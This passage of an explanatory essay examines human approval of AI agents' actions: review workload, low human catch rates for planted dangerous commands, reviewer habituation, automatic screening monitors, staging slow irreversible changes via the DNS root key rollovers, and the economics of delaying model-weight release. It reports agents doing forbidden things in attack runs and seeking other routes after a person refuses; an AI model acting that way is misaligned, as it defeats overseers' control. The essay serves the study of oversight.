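| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts to the prompt. Stating the combined effect as well may have made no difference, since the estimate ranges from 20 points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more. It didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of steps, where people approved 7 of 30 with either of the fuller prompts. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests, in a test where half the requests were harmful and they had good reason to be suspicious.

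A clearer display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. This happened in one user study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), where a new interface helped participants find errors faster but had no meaningful effect on accuracy. Reviewers' liking for a prompt is therefore a poor reason for an operator to choose it.

### The hours of review

Suppose a company's agents attempt 2,000 actions a day, the gate escalates 5% of them, and each review takes three minutes. The daily load is

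2,000 × 0.05 × 3 minutes = 300 minutes, or 5 hours

At 20%, human approval takes 20 hours a day. Each additional percentage point adds an hour a day, so a small change in the rule can add enough work for a full-time job.

A cautious gate may realistically request approval for around 20% of an agent's calls. When Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs, their gate would have requested approval 1,904 times across the 1,209 harmless runs, nine more than a simple rule that separates reading from writing. Those requests would have been 22% of the agent's calls, a rate that would mean nearly 22 hours of review a day for the company above. The agent had succeeded in 770 of the harmless runs, but only 119 of those would have finished without a request.

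Requiring approval only for high-severity actions would have cut the requests to 1,087, but it would have stopped only 9 of the 29 attacks that the full gate stopped. Nobody answered the requests, so these figures measure how many requests a rule generates and how many attacks it covers, but not how well people would have decided.

The three minutes are also an assumption, and people under pressure will take less. A reviewer with 400 requests in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study took about half a minute, and at that rate 400 requests would take about three hours and 20 minutes. The load then looks manageable, but only because the reviewer is checking very little.

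### How often people catch a dangerous request

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier post gave 93%. This may be close to the right rate, since most prompts are probably for safe commands. Anthropic separately estimates that only 0.8% of agents' calls appear irreversible, which is consistent with that. But the approval rate doesn't show whether reviewers notice the unsafe requests. Testing that requires planting a request they should refuse.

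Anthropic had a research vendor test human approval with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

These results come from a company explaining why it was about to remove most of the prompts, and the testers weren't working on their own code. Someone whose production database was at risk would presumably be more careful. Testers who got through more than 50 prompts may also have been quicker or less careful from the start, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline. But the catch rate would have to be several times higher for a stream of prompts to offer much protection.

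A low catch rate also changes the economics of review. In the earlier refund example, a catch rate of 13.6% raises the break-even point from 50 refunds to about 370.

Fatigue also develops over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests, or proposed code changes, from AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Many of the other reviews only commented on the change, without approving or rejecting it. The agents' code may have improved over those seven months, which would justify approving more of it, and the study didn't measure code quality. Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation as the explanation because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also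 tended to cut back most on comments. In the same projects, the approval rate for changes written by people fell.

Some users stop using approval prompts altogether. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. In 80 of the 290 reports of mishandled files, users had approved everything in advance. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or delivery pressure rather than growing trust. A gate therefore shouldn't stop requiring approval just because a user has quickly approved 50 actions.

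### Amazon's outages of March 2026

Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). One of them kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports, also from the Financial Times, that a briefing note for a meeting on 10 March described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors.

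Amazon reportedly responded by requiring more human approval. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's sign-off for every AI-assisted change. NDTV, citing internal documents that Business Insider had obtained, reported a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 of Amazon's most important systems. During the reset, engineers had to get two reviews and document each change before deploying it.

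Amazon disputes much of this. It says none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools, when an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It also says the report of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools is false. That denial doesn't clearly cover the reset, which reportedly applied to particular systems whether or not anyone had used AI.

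If Amazon's account is right, a sign-off rule for AI-assisted changes could easily have missed the incident. Bad advice leaves no trace in the code, so the rule would have applied only if the engineer had mentioned the tool. A rule based on the importance of the system, like the reported reset, would cover the change wherever the idea came from. A senior reviewer might also have known that the wiki was out of date, which is the kind of context that makes a human check worth having. But senior engineers are scarce, and having to sign off every AI-assisted change would soon leave them with the hours of review calculated above.

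### Asking less often

Critics of sign-off rules say that approvals slow work down and then turn into rubber-stamping, leaving the company with delays and little protection. The evidence mostly supports this criticism where people approve single steps all day. Defenders reply that the company should escalate fewer actions, have people review plans or policies instead of steps, or screen requests automatically first.

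Escalating 5% of actions instead of 20% saves 15 hours a day in the example, and saving copies, using drafts and setting budgets in advance can make many actions safe to run without approval. But escalating fewer actions doesn't keep reviewers attentive. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who gets 100 a day will see a harmful one about every ten days, and approving everything will be right 99.9% of the time.

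The operator therefore has to test the reviewers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends planting wrong proposals that the system blocks before they take effect, and recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals. If approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy than the written policy grants it. Such tests need a fair number of planted proposals, because a reviewer who catches nine of ten planted proposals could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

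User behaviour gives some support for reviewing plans. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its permission requests. Many of those plan rejections are probably disagreements about how to do the work rather than attempts to stop something dangerous, but they suggest that people read the plans. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also describes approving each action as "already showing strain" and lists plan review among the alternatives. But the gate still has to check every call because, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in a low-level input.

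Experienced users often watch the agent instead of approving each action. Anthropic found that they let Claude Code run without approvals in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users, but also interrupted it more often (in 9% of turns, compared with 5%). Watching can work well for a long job that starts to go wrong, but not for a single destructive call.

Policies that users set in advance did worse than expected in the one direct test. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The group with rules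 blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach. It got fewer prompts (10.9 instead of 18), but setting up the rules took time, so the total time was not reliably lower.

The rules failed mainly because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which postponed the decision, and then usually approved the action when the prompt came. A person had approved 133 of the 148 oversteps that ran in this group. A company's policy would probably do better, because specialists write it and can spend a week on it, but it will help very little if most of its rules are "ask".

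Automatic screening has the best evidence of the three replies. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that traces where the contents of each file came from. Used as a gate, it cut the number of attack runs in which one agent did something forbidden from 52 to 6 out of 120, while the number of harmless tasks completed fell only from 104 to 100. Screening also reduces interruptions. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 ordinary tool calls, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4%, and a block usually leads only to another attempt, because the agent can look for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Agents tend to look for another route after a person refuses, so the gate should record the outcome the person refused (deleting these records, say) and not just the command.

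A human reviewer after an automatic screen may add less than an operator hopes. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Together, the two checks would have blocked 89.6%, up from 89.0% for auto mode alone. The testers would probably have done better if they had been reviewing only a short list of doubtful cases. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending people the cases that the monitor can't decide, with a note of the missing evidence. Good human decisions also save the most work in these cases, because when their monitor had incomplete records and blocked every uncertain case, the share of harmless tasks completed fell to 76.7%.

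None of this means that people should stop reviewing agent actions. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Someone who reviews a handful of these changes a day, with a complete request and enough time to read each one, has a very different job from the 1,053 testers.

### When nobody has the evidence

Approval works worst for harm that is slow to appear. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people do programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made mistakes. Participants readily noticed mistakes that made the automatic checks fail, but they often missed defects in code that passed, and were highly confident anyway. Some ran general checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, and others misread evidence they already had.

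At the moment of approval, an action with a long detection delay looks like those silent defects. The dry run is clean, the first stage is healthy, and the reviewer has the same information as the gate. Experience doesn't help much. If harm takes 30 days to show and a reviewer answers 100 requests a day, the reviewer will answer about 3,000 more before the first mistake comes to light, and will meanwhile come to expect approvals to turn out fine.

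Approval can even make things worse, because an action with a name beside it in the log looks as if someone examined it, even if no one did. The gate should therefore leave an action's ratings unchanged after a human approves it. Approval doesn't reveal an unknown detection delay or extend a backup that expires too early.

A reviewer can improve the decision by adding a fact. If an accountant knows that only the January accounts use the tax numbers, the gate can delay the deletion until those accounts are finished, or keep a copy until February. Extra signatures don't help if nobody in the company can fill in the entry for "expected time to visible harm", because everyone who signs is guessing.

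## Making global and slow actions testable

If nobody knows when an action's harm would appear, changing the action sometimes helps, but collecting more approvals doesn't. Engineers can often split up a change that affects everything at once and causes harm late, so that most of it becomes ordinary work that a gate can stage, monitor and undo.

### Why the safeguards fail together

Suppose an agent at a health charity publishes 500,000 patients' survey answers with the names removed. Eighteen months later, somebody compares the answers with a newly leaked customer list and identifies many of the patients.

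A cap could have limited the agent to 5,000 answers at first, but the agent would have published the rest long before that release showed any harm 18 months later. If the delay averages 18 months and follows the exponential curve used earlier, a 30-day observation window would reveal only about 5% of such harm. The charity can't recall downloaded copies, even though it can take the page down in a minute. A rehearsal can't include a leak that hasn't happened yet, and a person asked to approve the release would have only the evidence already available to the gate.

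The same long delay defeats nearly all of the charity's safeguards, so they tend to fail together, much as agents built on the same model do. An operator who only counts safeguards will feel much safer than they should.

Actions are a problem when they combine wide reach with a long delay before their effects show. If harm shows quickly, a first stage or a rehearsal can catch it, and if the reach is small, the company can usually survive finding out late. So it is often enough to narrow the reach, shorten the delay, or keep the action reversible for longer.

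### Taking a change apart

Most large changes consist of many steps that engineers can undo and one that they can't. Suppose an agent has to replace an old customer database. It can build the new one, copy the data and redirect other programs. Engineers can undo all of this while the old database exists, but deleting that database is final. An agent that treats the whole job as one task may delete it the same afternoon. The gate should therefore rate the deletion separately and hold it until the year-end accounts have run, even though the company has to pay for two databases until then.

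Engineers can also run the old and new systems side by side. A new billing program can calculate every invoice for a year while the old one still sends the bills, so engineers can find any differences without overcharging anyone. This doubles the work, and it doesn't show how customers would react to the new invoices, because they never see them.

Another technique is a brownout, in which the old system is switched off briefly. Any program that needs it during that time fails while someone can still switch it back on. A ten-minute brownout will catch a program that uses the system every minute, but has only about a 1 in 4,300 chance of catching a job that runs for a moment once a month. Longer brownouts that include a billing run catch more dependent programs but do more damage.

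Engineers can sometimes measure signs of trouble before any harm occurs. Before invoices fail, for example, they can count the programs that still read the old database, although the count doesn't show how much each program matters.

Public notice is for dependents the engineers can't find, and it works only if those dependents read it and know it concerns them. The internet's root servers, which hold the top level of its address book, have sometimes changed addresses. Thirteen years after one of them moved, its old address still received about 400 queries a second from some 130,000 sources, according to earlier research cited in *Roll, Roll, Roll your Root* (Müller, Thomas and colleagues, 2019).

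An expiry date limits the harm from forgetting to revoke something. If an agent gives a contractor access to a database, the access can end after 90 days unless somebody renews it. But expiry can also be global and slow. If an agent issues one-year security certificates to 3,000 servers on the same day, all the certificates will expire together a year later. Staggering the expiry dates prevents the servers from all failing at once.

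### Replacing the internet's root key

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Programs called resolvers, many of them run by internet providers, look up names for users. A forged answer could send users to a fake website, so many resolvers validate answers by checking their digital signatures. The root's signature confirms the keys of .com, and .com's signature confirms the keys of example.com. No higher level exists to confirm the root's own key, so every validating resolver has to hold a copy of the root's public key (the key signing key, or KSK).

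ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's names, has replaced this key twice, in 2018 and 2026. After each replacement, the root's list of keys is signed only with the new key. A resolver that holds only the old key then rejects the list, and its users can't reach websites by name.

ICANN can't try the switch on part of the internet. The single root's servers all publish the same signed list, and a resolver may query any of them, so putting a different signature on one server wouldn't confine the test to one group of users. ICANN also doesn't run the resolvers that might fail or have a full list of them, so it can't pick a safe 1% to go first.

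The harm is slow to appear for two reasons. A resolver that fails to learn the new key keeps working for as long as the old key is in use, which can be years. After the switch, resolvers may also keep a cached copy of the old key list for 48 hours. In 2018, Müller and colleagues found that 7% of the resolvers they monitored had the new list within an hour, over half had it after 16 hours, and 99.5% of their measurement points had it after 48 hours. One large European provider fetched the old list just before the switch to see how others fared first.

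ICANN therefore spreads each replacement over several years. The dates for the second replacement come from IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* and *Root KSK Ceremonies*. IANA is the part of ICANN's work that includes managing the key.

| Step | First replacement | Second replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Generate the new key | October 2016 | April 2024 |
| Publish it beside the old one | July 2017 | January 2025 |
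| Resolvers start to trust it | August 2017 | February 2025 |
| Sign with the new key only | October 2018 | October 2026 |
| Revoke the old key | January 2019 | Due January 2027 |
| Remove the old key from the list | March 2019 | Due March 2027 |
| Delete the old key | May to August 2019 | Due from April 2027 |

During the long standby, nothing depends on the new key. Resolvers that update automatically accept it only after they have seen it in the list, signed by the old key, for 30 days, so a thief with the old key can't install a new one immediately. The standby also lets ICANN switch early in an emergency, as IANA explains.

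For three months after the switch, ICANN can still go back to the old key. A resolver that has failed caches the failure only briefly before it queries again, so it should pick up a reversal quickly. Revoking the old key signals resolvers to stop trusting it, which makes going back much harder, and deleting it makes going back impossible.

### The warning that stopped the 2017 switch

ICANN originally planned the first switch for 11 October 2017. That year, some resolvers began using a new protocol to report which keys they held. By September, two of the 13 root servers were receiving reports from about 1,300 addresses a day. Most of these resolvers had accepted the new key in August, as soon as the 30 days were up. But 6% to 8% still had only the old one, according to CircleID (2017), and that share had stopped falling.

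*Root KSK rollover postponed*, from the Dutch domain registry SIDN, estimates that about 750 million people used validating resolvers. If 8% had lost access, that would have been 60 million people, though nobody knew whether the share of resolvers matched the share of users. Two weeks before the date, ICANN (2017) postponed the switch because a "significant number of resolvers" weren't ready. It suspected that some operators had configured their software wrongly and that one widely used program wasn't updating its key.

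In early 2018 the share of addresses reporting only the old key rose well above 8%, although resolvers had had months to learn the new one. Researchers compared the reports with other queries from the same addresses and found that many of the addresses had sent a single report and almost nothing else, whereas a busy provider's resolver would have sent far more.

Many of these addresses had also looked up the website of one company that sold a virtual private network (VPN), a service that carries users' traffic through its own network. The company's Android app contained a small resolver with a file that listed only the old key. The company confirmed the fault in April and updated its products, and by mid-2018 the share had fallen back to about 8%.

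The reports were accurate, since the app lacked the new key, but they were a poor measure of how many internet users were at risk, because a phone running the app counted as much as a resolver that served millions of people. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) describes other problems with the early reports. Some resolvers listed keys the root had never used, and some addresses reported the new key on one occasion and only the old one on another, perhaps because several resolvers shared an address.

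ICANN went ahead with the switch in October 2018, when the indicator was at about the same level that had led it to postpone a year earlier. The extra year was useful mainly because people used it to learn how to interpret the indicator. Researchers had investigated who was sending the reports and estimated that the switch would affect few users. ICANN and Verisign, a company that runs two of the root servers, had also contacted software developers who had forgotten to add the new key.

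### October 2018 and the months after

ICANN switched keys on 11 October 2018. Of the 35,719 resolver addresses that Müller and colleagues monitored, 2.7% began to reject valid answers within the next 56 hours and 2.1% stopped validating, though not always because of the new key. For 359 resolvers, a jump in requests for the key list suggested that the switch was the cause. Of these, 218 recovered within an hour and 138 took longer, with a median of over 39 hours. The other three hadn't recovered when the measurements ended.

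About 1% of the measurement points had no working resolver at some stage, most of them for an hour or less. The Irish provider Eir had a well-publicised outage. Its resolvers' requests for the key list peaked a day after the switch, which is consistent with the old list expiring from their caches.

ICANN and its community had agreed in advance how much disruption would justify reversing the switch. Four days after it, ICANN (2018) reported that disruption had not come close to that threshold. Setting the threshold early was wise, because people who have spent years preparing a change are poorly placed to decide how much damage is too much while the change is under way.

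Three months later, ICANN revoked the old key. Everyone involved expected this to be a non-event, according to Verisign's *Unexpected Effects of the 2018 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2019). Daily requests for the key list at Verisign's two root servers had already risen from about 15 million before the switch to about 75 million after it. Within a day of the revocation they exceeded 200 million, and by 21 March 2019 they had reached 1.15 billion, nearly 7% of the servers' traffic. They subsided as soon as ICANN removed the old key from the list on 22 March.

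Müller and colleagues suspect that bugs in BIND, a common resolver program, made some copies request the key list repeatedly. One source of these requests was a class exercise that a university had left running. Users seem to have noticed nothing, probably because other resolvers answered for the broken ones. The planners had instead worried that the key list, which was longest after the revocation, would be too large for some networks to deliver, but its size caused very few problems.

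Years of preparation had therefore not revealed how resolvers would react to the revocation. But because ICANN spaced the steps months apart, researchers could tell which one had set off the flood. This would have been much harder if ICANN had switched keys and revoked the old one on the same day.

### October 2026

Before the second switch, the early indicators differed widely. According to Wessels and Arends, more than 95% of the resolvers that reported their keys had the new one. APNIC, the registry that allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, tried to measure users instead by putting test lookups in online advertisements. In April 2026 it could confirm the new key for under 20% of the users whose resolvers validated answers (*Rolling the root key*, 2026).

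APNIC estimates that about 35% of internet users rely entirely on such resolvers. If the unconfirmed 80% of them had lacked the key, the switch would have cut off more than a quarter of the internet's users. APNIC didn't believe this either. Its test relies on a resolver returning an error under certain conditions, but software that receives an error often queries another resolver, which may not support the test. Adding one more lookup to the test lowered the result from 17% to 12%. The test also confirmed the old key for well under half of these users, although their resolvers couldn't have validated anything without it.

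ICANN switched the DNS root zone's key on 11 October 2026. Two days later, Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* reported no known major disruptions but noted that caches could still be delaying failures. On the morning after the switch, Google's public resolver was still serving the old list of keys. An administrator reported that mail was stuck on servers running older versions of Ubuntu, and the owner of an ASUS router found that the router had only the old key.

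On 15 October, ICANN announced that the switch had gone to plan and that it was assessing reports of affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. The revocation, the step that caused the flood in 2019, is due on 11 January 2027.

The 95% figure was evidently the better guide this time, but that was hard to know in advance. APNIC's *Analyzing the KSK roll* (2018) distinguishes measurements that predict what will happen from those that record what happened. An operator needs both, because only the records can show whether the predictions were right. Before relying on an indicator, the operator should also try it on a case with a known answer, as APNIC did in its test of the old key, and find out how many people each unit of the indicator represents.

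A false warning can also do much less harm than a false all-clear. ICANN spent an extra year with a key that still worked because it heeded a warning that may have been exaggerated. If it had instead relied on a false all-clear, millions of people could have been cut off.

### Three actions by an agent

A gate can treat an agent's global and slow actions in the same way by requiring separate requests for the preparation and the final step. Approval of one shouldn't cover the other, and the credentials for the preparation shouldn't permit the final step. For example, the old root key is deleted in a separate ceremony, more than six months after the switch.

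Suppose an agent working on a note-taking app wants to change the default for all users so that anyone with a link can read a shared note, not just invited people. The company can limit the effects by changing 1% of accounts first, but those users might not find out for months that their private notes were circulating. To find problems sooner, it can count how many notes uninvited people open and ask some of the affected users who they think can read their notes. A wrong answer is a warning even if nobody has read anything private yet.

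To make the change reversible, the company has to store each user's own choice separately from the default. Otherwise, after switching back, it can't tell who wanted open links. The final step is to remove the old option from the software. The company can announce a date for the removal, then switch the option off for a few hours beforehand to find the programs that still need it. If strangers have already read some notes, the company can't undo that.

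Defaults also survive in copies that the company doesn't control. By the end of July 2019, four months after ICANN removed the old root key from its list, almost 39% of reporting resolvers listed that key again. A likely cause was software that still shipped with it, including a widely used version of Ubuntu. Agents may add to this problem if they repeat the VPN company's mistake and write the current key into a program as a fixed value. In *Key change*, Branscombe (2026) expected most people not to notice the 2026 switch unless AI-written code had set up its own DNS configuration.

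An agent might remove 200,000 customer conversations from a company's training data because it mistakes them for duplicates. Every model later trained on that data could be worse, but nobody would see the effect until the company had trained one and customers had used it for a while. The change is easy to reverse before then if the agent creates a new version of the data and can't alter the original.

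The company can look for the harm early by training two small models, one on each version of the data, and comparing them. The test has to cover what the agent removed. If the missing conversations concern one customer in 200, a general test of 1,000 questions would include only about five on that subject. A fall in accuracy from 90% to 70% on those five would mean roughly one more wrong answer, which is easy to miss. A few hundred questions on the subject would show the fall much more clearly. Some faults may still go undetected because they appear only in large models.

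After training the full model, the company can run it beside the previous one on the same requests before using it to answer customers. The company should record which version of the data each model used, so that it knows which models to withdraw if the deletion turns out to be a mistake. Deleting the original data comes last and can wait until customers have used the new model through at least one full business cycle. Keeping the data until then lets the company retrain if necessary, at a cost, but it can't take back answers customers have already received from a faulty model, or remove that model's text from data that others have collected.

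The health charity's dataset release is the hardest of the three actions to split into stages. The charity can start by letting a few researchers analyse the survey on its own computers, without downloading it, and give their access an expiry date. That stage is small, and the charity can end it at any time. It can also tell patients about the planned release several months ahead, so that they can withdraw their answers before the data is published.

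The charity can test for this harm by paying specialists to try to identify the patients. If they succeed, the charity learns of the danger before publishing anything rather than 18 months afterwards. If they fail with all of 1,000 patients chosen at random, the true share they could identify may still be as high as 0.3%, or 1,500 of the 500,000. The test also can't cover data that becomes available later, such as a customer list that leaks next year.

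Supervised access may be enough for most researchers, in which case the charity never has to offer an open download. If it does offer one, the download will still be global and irreversible despite this preparation, and the specialists' test covers only today's methods and data.

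## Deciding on actions that no test can cover

The charity's open download is one of a few actions whose effects stay global and slow to appear however well people prepare. Releasing an insect to eat a weed is another. Scientists can study the insect in cages first, but nobody can recall it once it breeds in the wild, and years may pass before anyone notices it eating other plants. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, is a third. Anyone who has the weights can run a copy, and Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* warns that others can retrain the model to get around its safeguards.

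Suppose an AI company has a model that is unusually good at finding security holes in software. The agent that manages its releases proposes publishing the weights so that hospitals and volunteers who maintain free software can check their own code, but criminals could use the weights too. The company has already tested the model and offered it online to selected customers, whose access it can monitor and cut off. It still doesn't know what strangers would do with their own copies over the next few years.

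### What waiting is worth

Economists first worked on this problem with forests. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to open a virgin redwood forest to logging or keep it for recreation, an example that Sunstein (2008) retells in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public woodland. In both cases, people can delay cutting the trees but can't undo it. Keeping the choice open therefore has value if people will know more later. Economists call this quasi-option value.

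Suppose publishing the weights gains $10 million with probability 0.92 and loses $100 million otherwise. A gain or loss that comes one period later counts for 10% less.

| Choice | Calculation | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 100 | 1.20 |
| Wait, learn the truth, publish only if it is safe | 0.92 × 9 | 8.28 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then publish | 0.92 × 9 − 0.08 × 90 | 1.08 |

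Publishing now is worth 1.20, so it looks better than not publishing, but waiting for the answer is worth 8.28, almost seven times as much. Waiting without new information is worth only 1.08, because the company takes the same gamble a period later. The difference between the two, 8.28 − 1.08 = 7.20, is the quasi-option value, and it equals the expected loss that the company avoids by knowing the truth. A mandatory delay therefore helps only if information arrives before anyone takes the action.

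Quasi-option value is easy to confuse with the overall advantage of waiting, and Fisher and Hanemann wrote *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) partly to correct that mistake. Quasi-option value is never negative, but the overall advantage of waiting can be. For example, if a rival were about to publish a similar model, the company's own release might matter 90% less a period later. Waiting for the truth would then be worth only 0.92, and publishing now would be better.

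The information doesn't have to be complete. Let *λ* be the chance that a study finds the danger if there is one. If the company publishes whenever the study finds nothing, waiting is worth

1.08 + 7.20 × *λ*

This exceeds 1.20 once *λ* is above about 1.7%. Even a study with a 1 in 50 chance of finding a real danger would justify the wait, because the loss from waiting is so small in this example.

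The value of publishing now is much more sensitive to the chance of harm. It falls to zero if that chance is 1 in 11 (9.1%) instead of 8%, and at 10% the company has an expected loss of 1. Nobody can estimate the danger of an unprecedented release to within a percentage point or two, so the company would do better to find out what it could learn before publishing, and how.

### Learning without acting

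Fisher and Hanemann distinguish learning that requires taking the action from learning that doesn't. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to learn whether a site has oil, but biologists can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants without cutting the forest down. Fisher and Hanemann think the second kind is more common where the main uncertainty is about environmental harm, although somebody still has to pay for the research.

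The AI company can learn much in the second way. It can pay specialists to attack test systems with the model, study what its online customers try to do, and watch what happens after somebody else publishes a comparable model. The wait for a comparable model might be short, since the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) put published models less than a year behind the leading unpublished ones. A delay should come with a list of such work. The 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models offered a rough version by asking laboratories to spend the time developing shared safety protocols.

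Economists disagree about whether society learns the risks of AI by waiting or by using it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a society that learns about the risks over time, and find that it should adopt the technology gradually. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replies that some harms appear only in real use. For example, a laboratory test can measure how a tutoring program answers questions, but not how it will change the habits of a generation of students. If so, delaying adoption also delays learning about these harms, and adopting sooner can be the better policy, especially if people can stop using the technology later.

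Gans's assumption about learning can be applied to the example. Let the company release the model to a share *x* of the world, with a chance *x* that any danger shows within the first period. If nothing shows, it releases the rest. The whole plan is worth

1.20 × *x* + 1.08 × (1 − *x*) + 7.20 × *x* × (1 − *x*)

The last term is the value of learning. It is largest when *x* is one half, where the plan is worth 2.94, more than twice as much as publishing everything now. It is zero when *x* is 0, because nobody learns anything, and when *x* is 1, because nothing is left to decide.

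Once one stranger can copy published weights, everyone can, so *x* jumps almost straight to 1. Even if a partial release were possible, slow harm would probably not show up within the period. Gans's argument is a good one for a hospital that could try an AI system on one ward and switch it off, but it is not a reason to publish weights sooner.

### Precaution and its critics

Many people would refuse to publish until they knew more. This is the idea behind precautionary principles, which vary widely in strength. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares two well-known versions. The Rio Declaration of 1992 rules out using scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread statement of 1998 goes further by putting the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity and requiring a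 process that includes the people the activity might affect.

Under the Rio version, the AI company couldn't skip a cheap safeguard just because nobody had proved the danger. The Wingspread version would also require it to make the case that publishing the weights is safe, which is hard because no finite set of tests can show that no criminal will find a use for them.

Philosophers have tried to turn precaution into exact rules, but the rules can conflict. One of the encyclopedia's examples is a lake that seems to be dying. Treating it with iron acetate might save it, might fail or might be unnecessary, and would do some harm to animals that drink the water. The death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5.

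- The maximin rule picks the option whose worst result is least bad. Treatment could end in −17 (a dead lake and harmed animals) and doing nothing in −12, so the rule is to do nothing.
- The minimax regret rule picks the option that could fall least far short of the best choice in hindsight. Treatment could fall short by 5 and doing nothing by 7, so the rule is to treat the lake.

Both rules oppose publishing the weights in the example, because the possible loss of 100 is much larger than the forgone gain of 10. But maximin would also oppose it if the chance of harm were one in a million. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits maximin to cases where the threat is realistic, the outcome would be unacceptable, nobody can estimate the probabilities, and people care little about gains above a guaranteed minimum. The last condition is doubtful here, because a hospital with an undiscovered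 security hole may care a great deal about those gains.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) generalizes that point, arguing that a strong precautionary principle gives no direction because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk. If the company withholds its model, for example, hospitals keep running software with holes that the model would have found.

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) quantifies this objection. Well-funded attackers can steal a model, train their own or use a foreign one, while small defenders often can't. In Commey's baseline, attackers find an adequate substitute after 1.05 years on average and defenders after 1.43 years. After one year of withholding, about 61% of attackers would have a substitute but only 50% of defenders, so publication would help defenders more.

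This comparison doesn't settle the matter in favour of publishing, because its rates are assumptions and it leaves out opportunists, such as a bored teenager or a petty fraudster, who have no other way to get such a model and would gain its full power. Commey compares four policies: controlled access, a head start for selected defenders, published weights with safeguards, and published weights with few restrictions. Each is best under some assumptions.

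The head start protects people only if defenders fix their software before the public release and before attackers find a substitute. If defenders take six months on average and attackers find substitutes at Commey's rate, a six-month head start succeeds about 52% of the time, and a one-year head start about 64%. Even a much longer head start can't succeed more than 68% of the time, because attackers find a substitute before defenders finish in the other 32% of cases.

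Defenders of precaution reply that Sunstein attacks a version few people hold. Most versions apply only to severe threats, and in past cases such as asbestos the risks of acting and not acting were far from equal. Sunstein also accepts narrower principles. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) recommends paying for an "option" to prevent an irreversible harm later, and taking special care where the worst case is a catastrophe. For the weights, this means keeping the model online and under control while the company learns more, and accepting the loss of some benefit.

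### When the evidence comes too late

The historian of science David Collingridge explained in 1980 why such decisions are hard. People can control a technology easily when it is new, but they don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do, control is expensive and slow. The company can stop its release today by withholding one signature, but it has almost no evidence either way. Two years after publication it would have plenty of evidence, but copies would be on thousands of computers.

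Collingridge's remedies are less well known than the dilemma. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), describe some of them, including keeping several technical options open and preferring decisions that are easy to correct if they prove wrong. Collingridge also wanted society to avoid decisions that it can't take in small steps. That counts against publishing the weights, but not against widening online access, which the company can do one group of customers at a time. The drawback of flexibility is that large, inflexible systems are often cheaper to run while all goes well.

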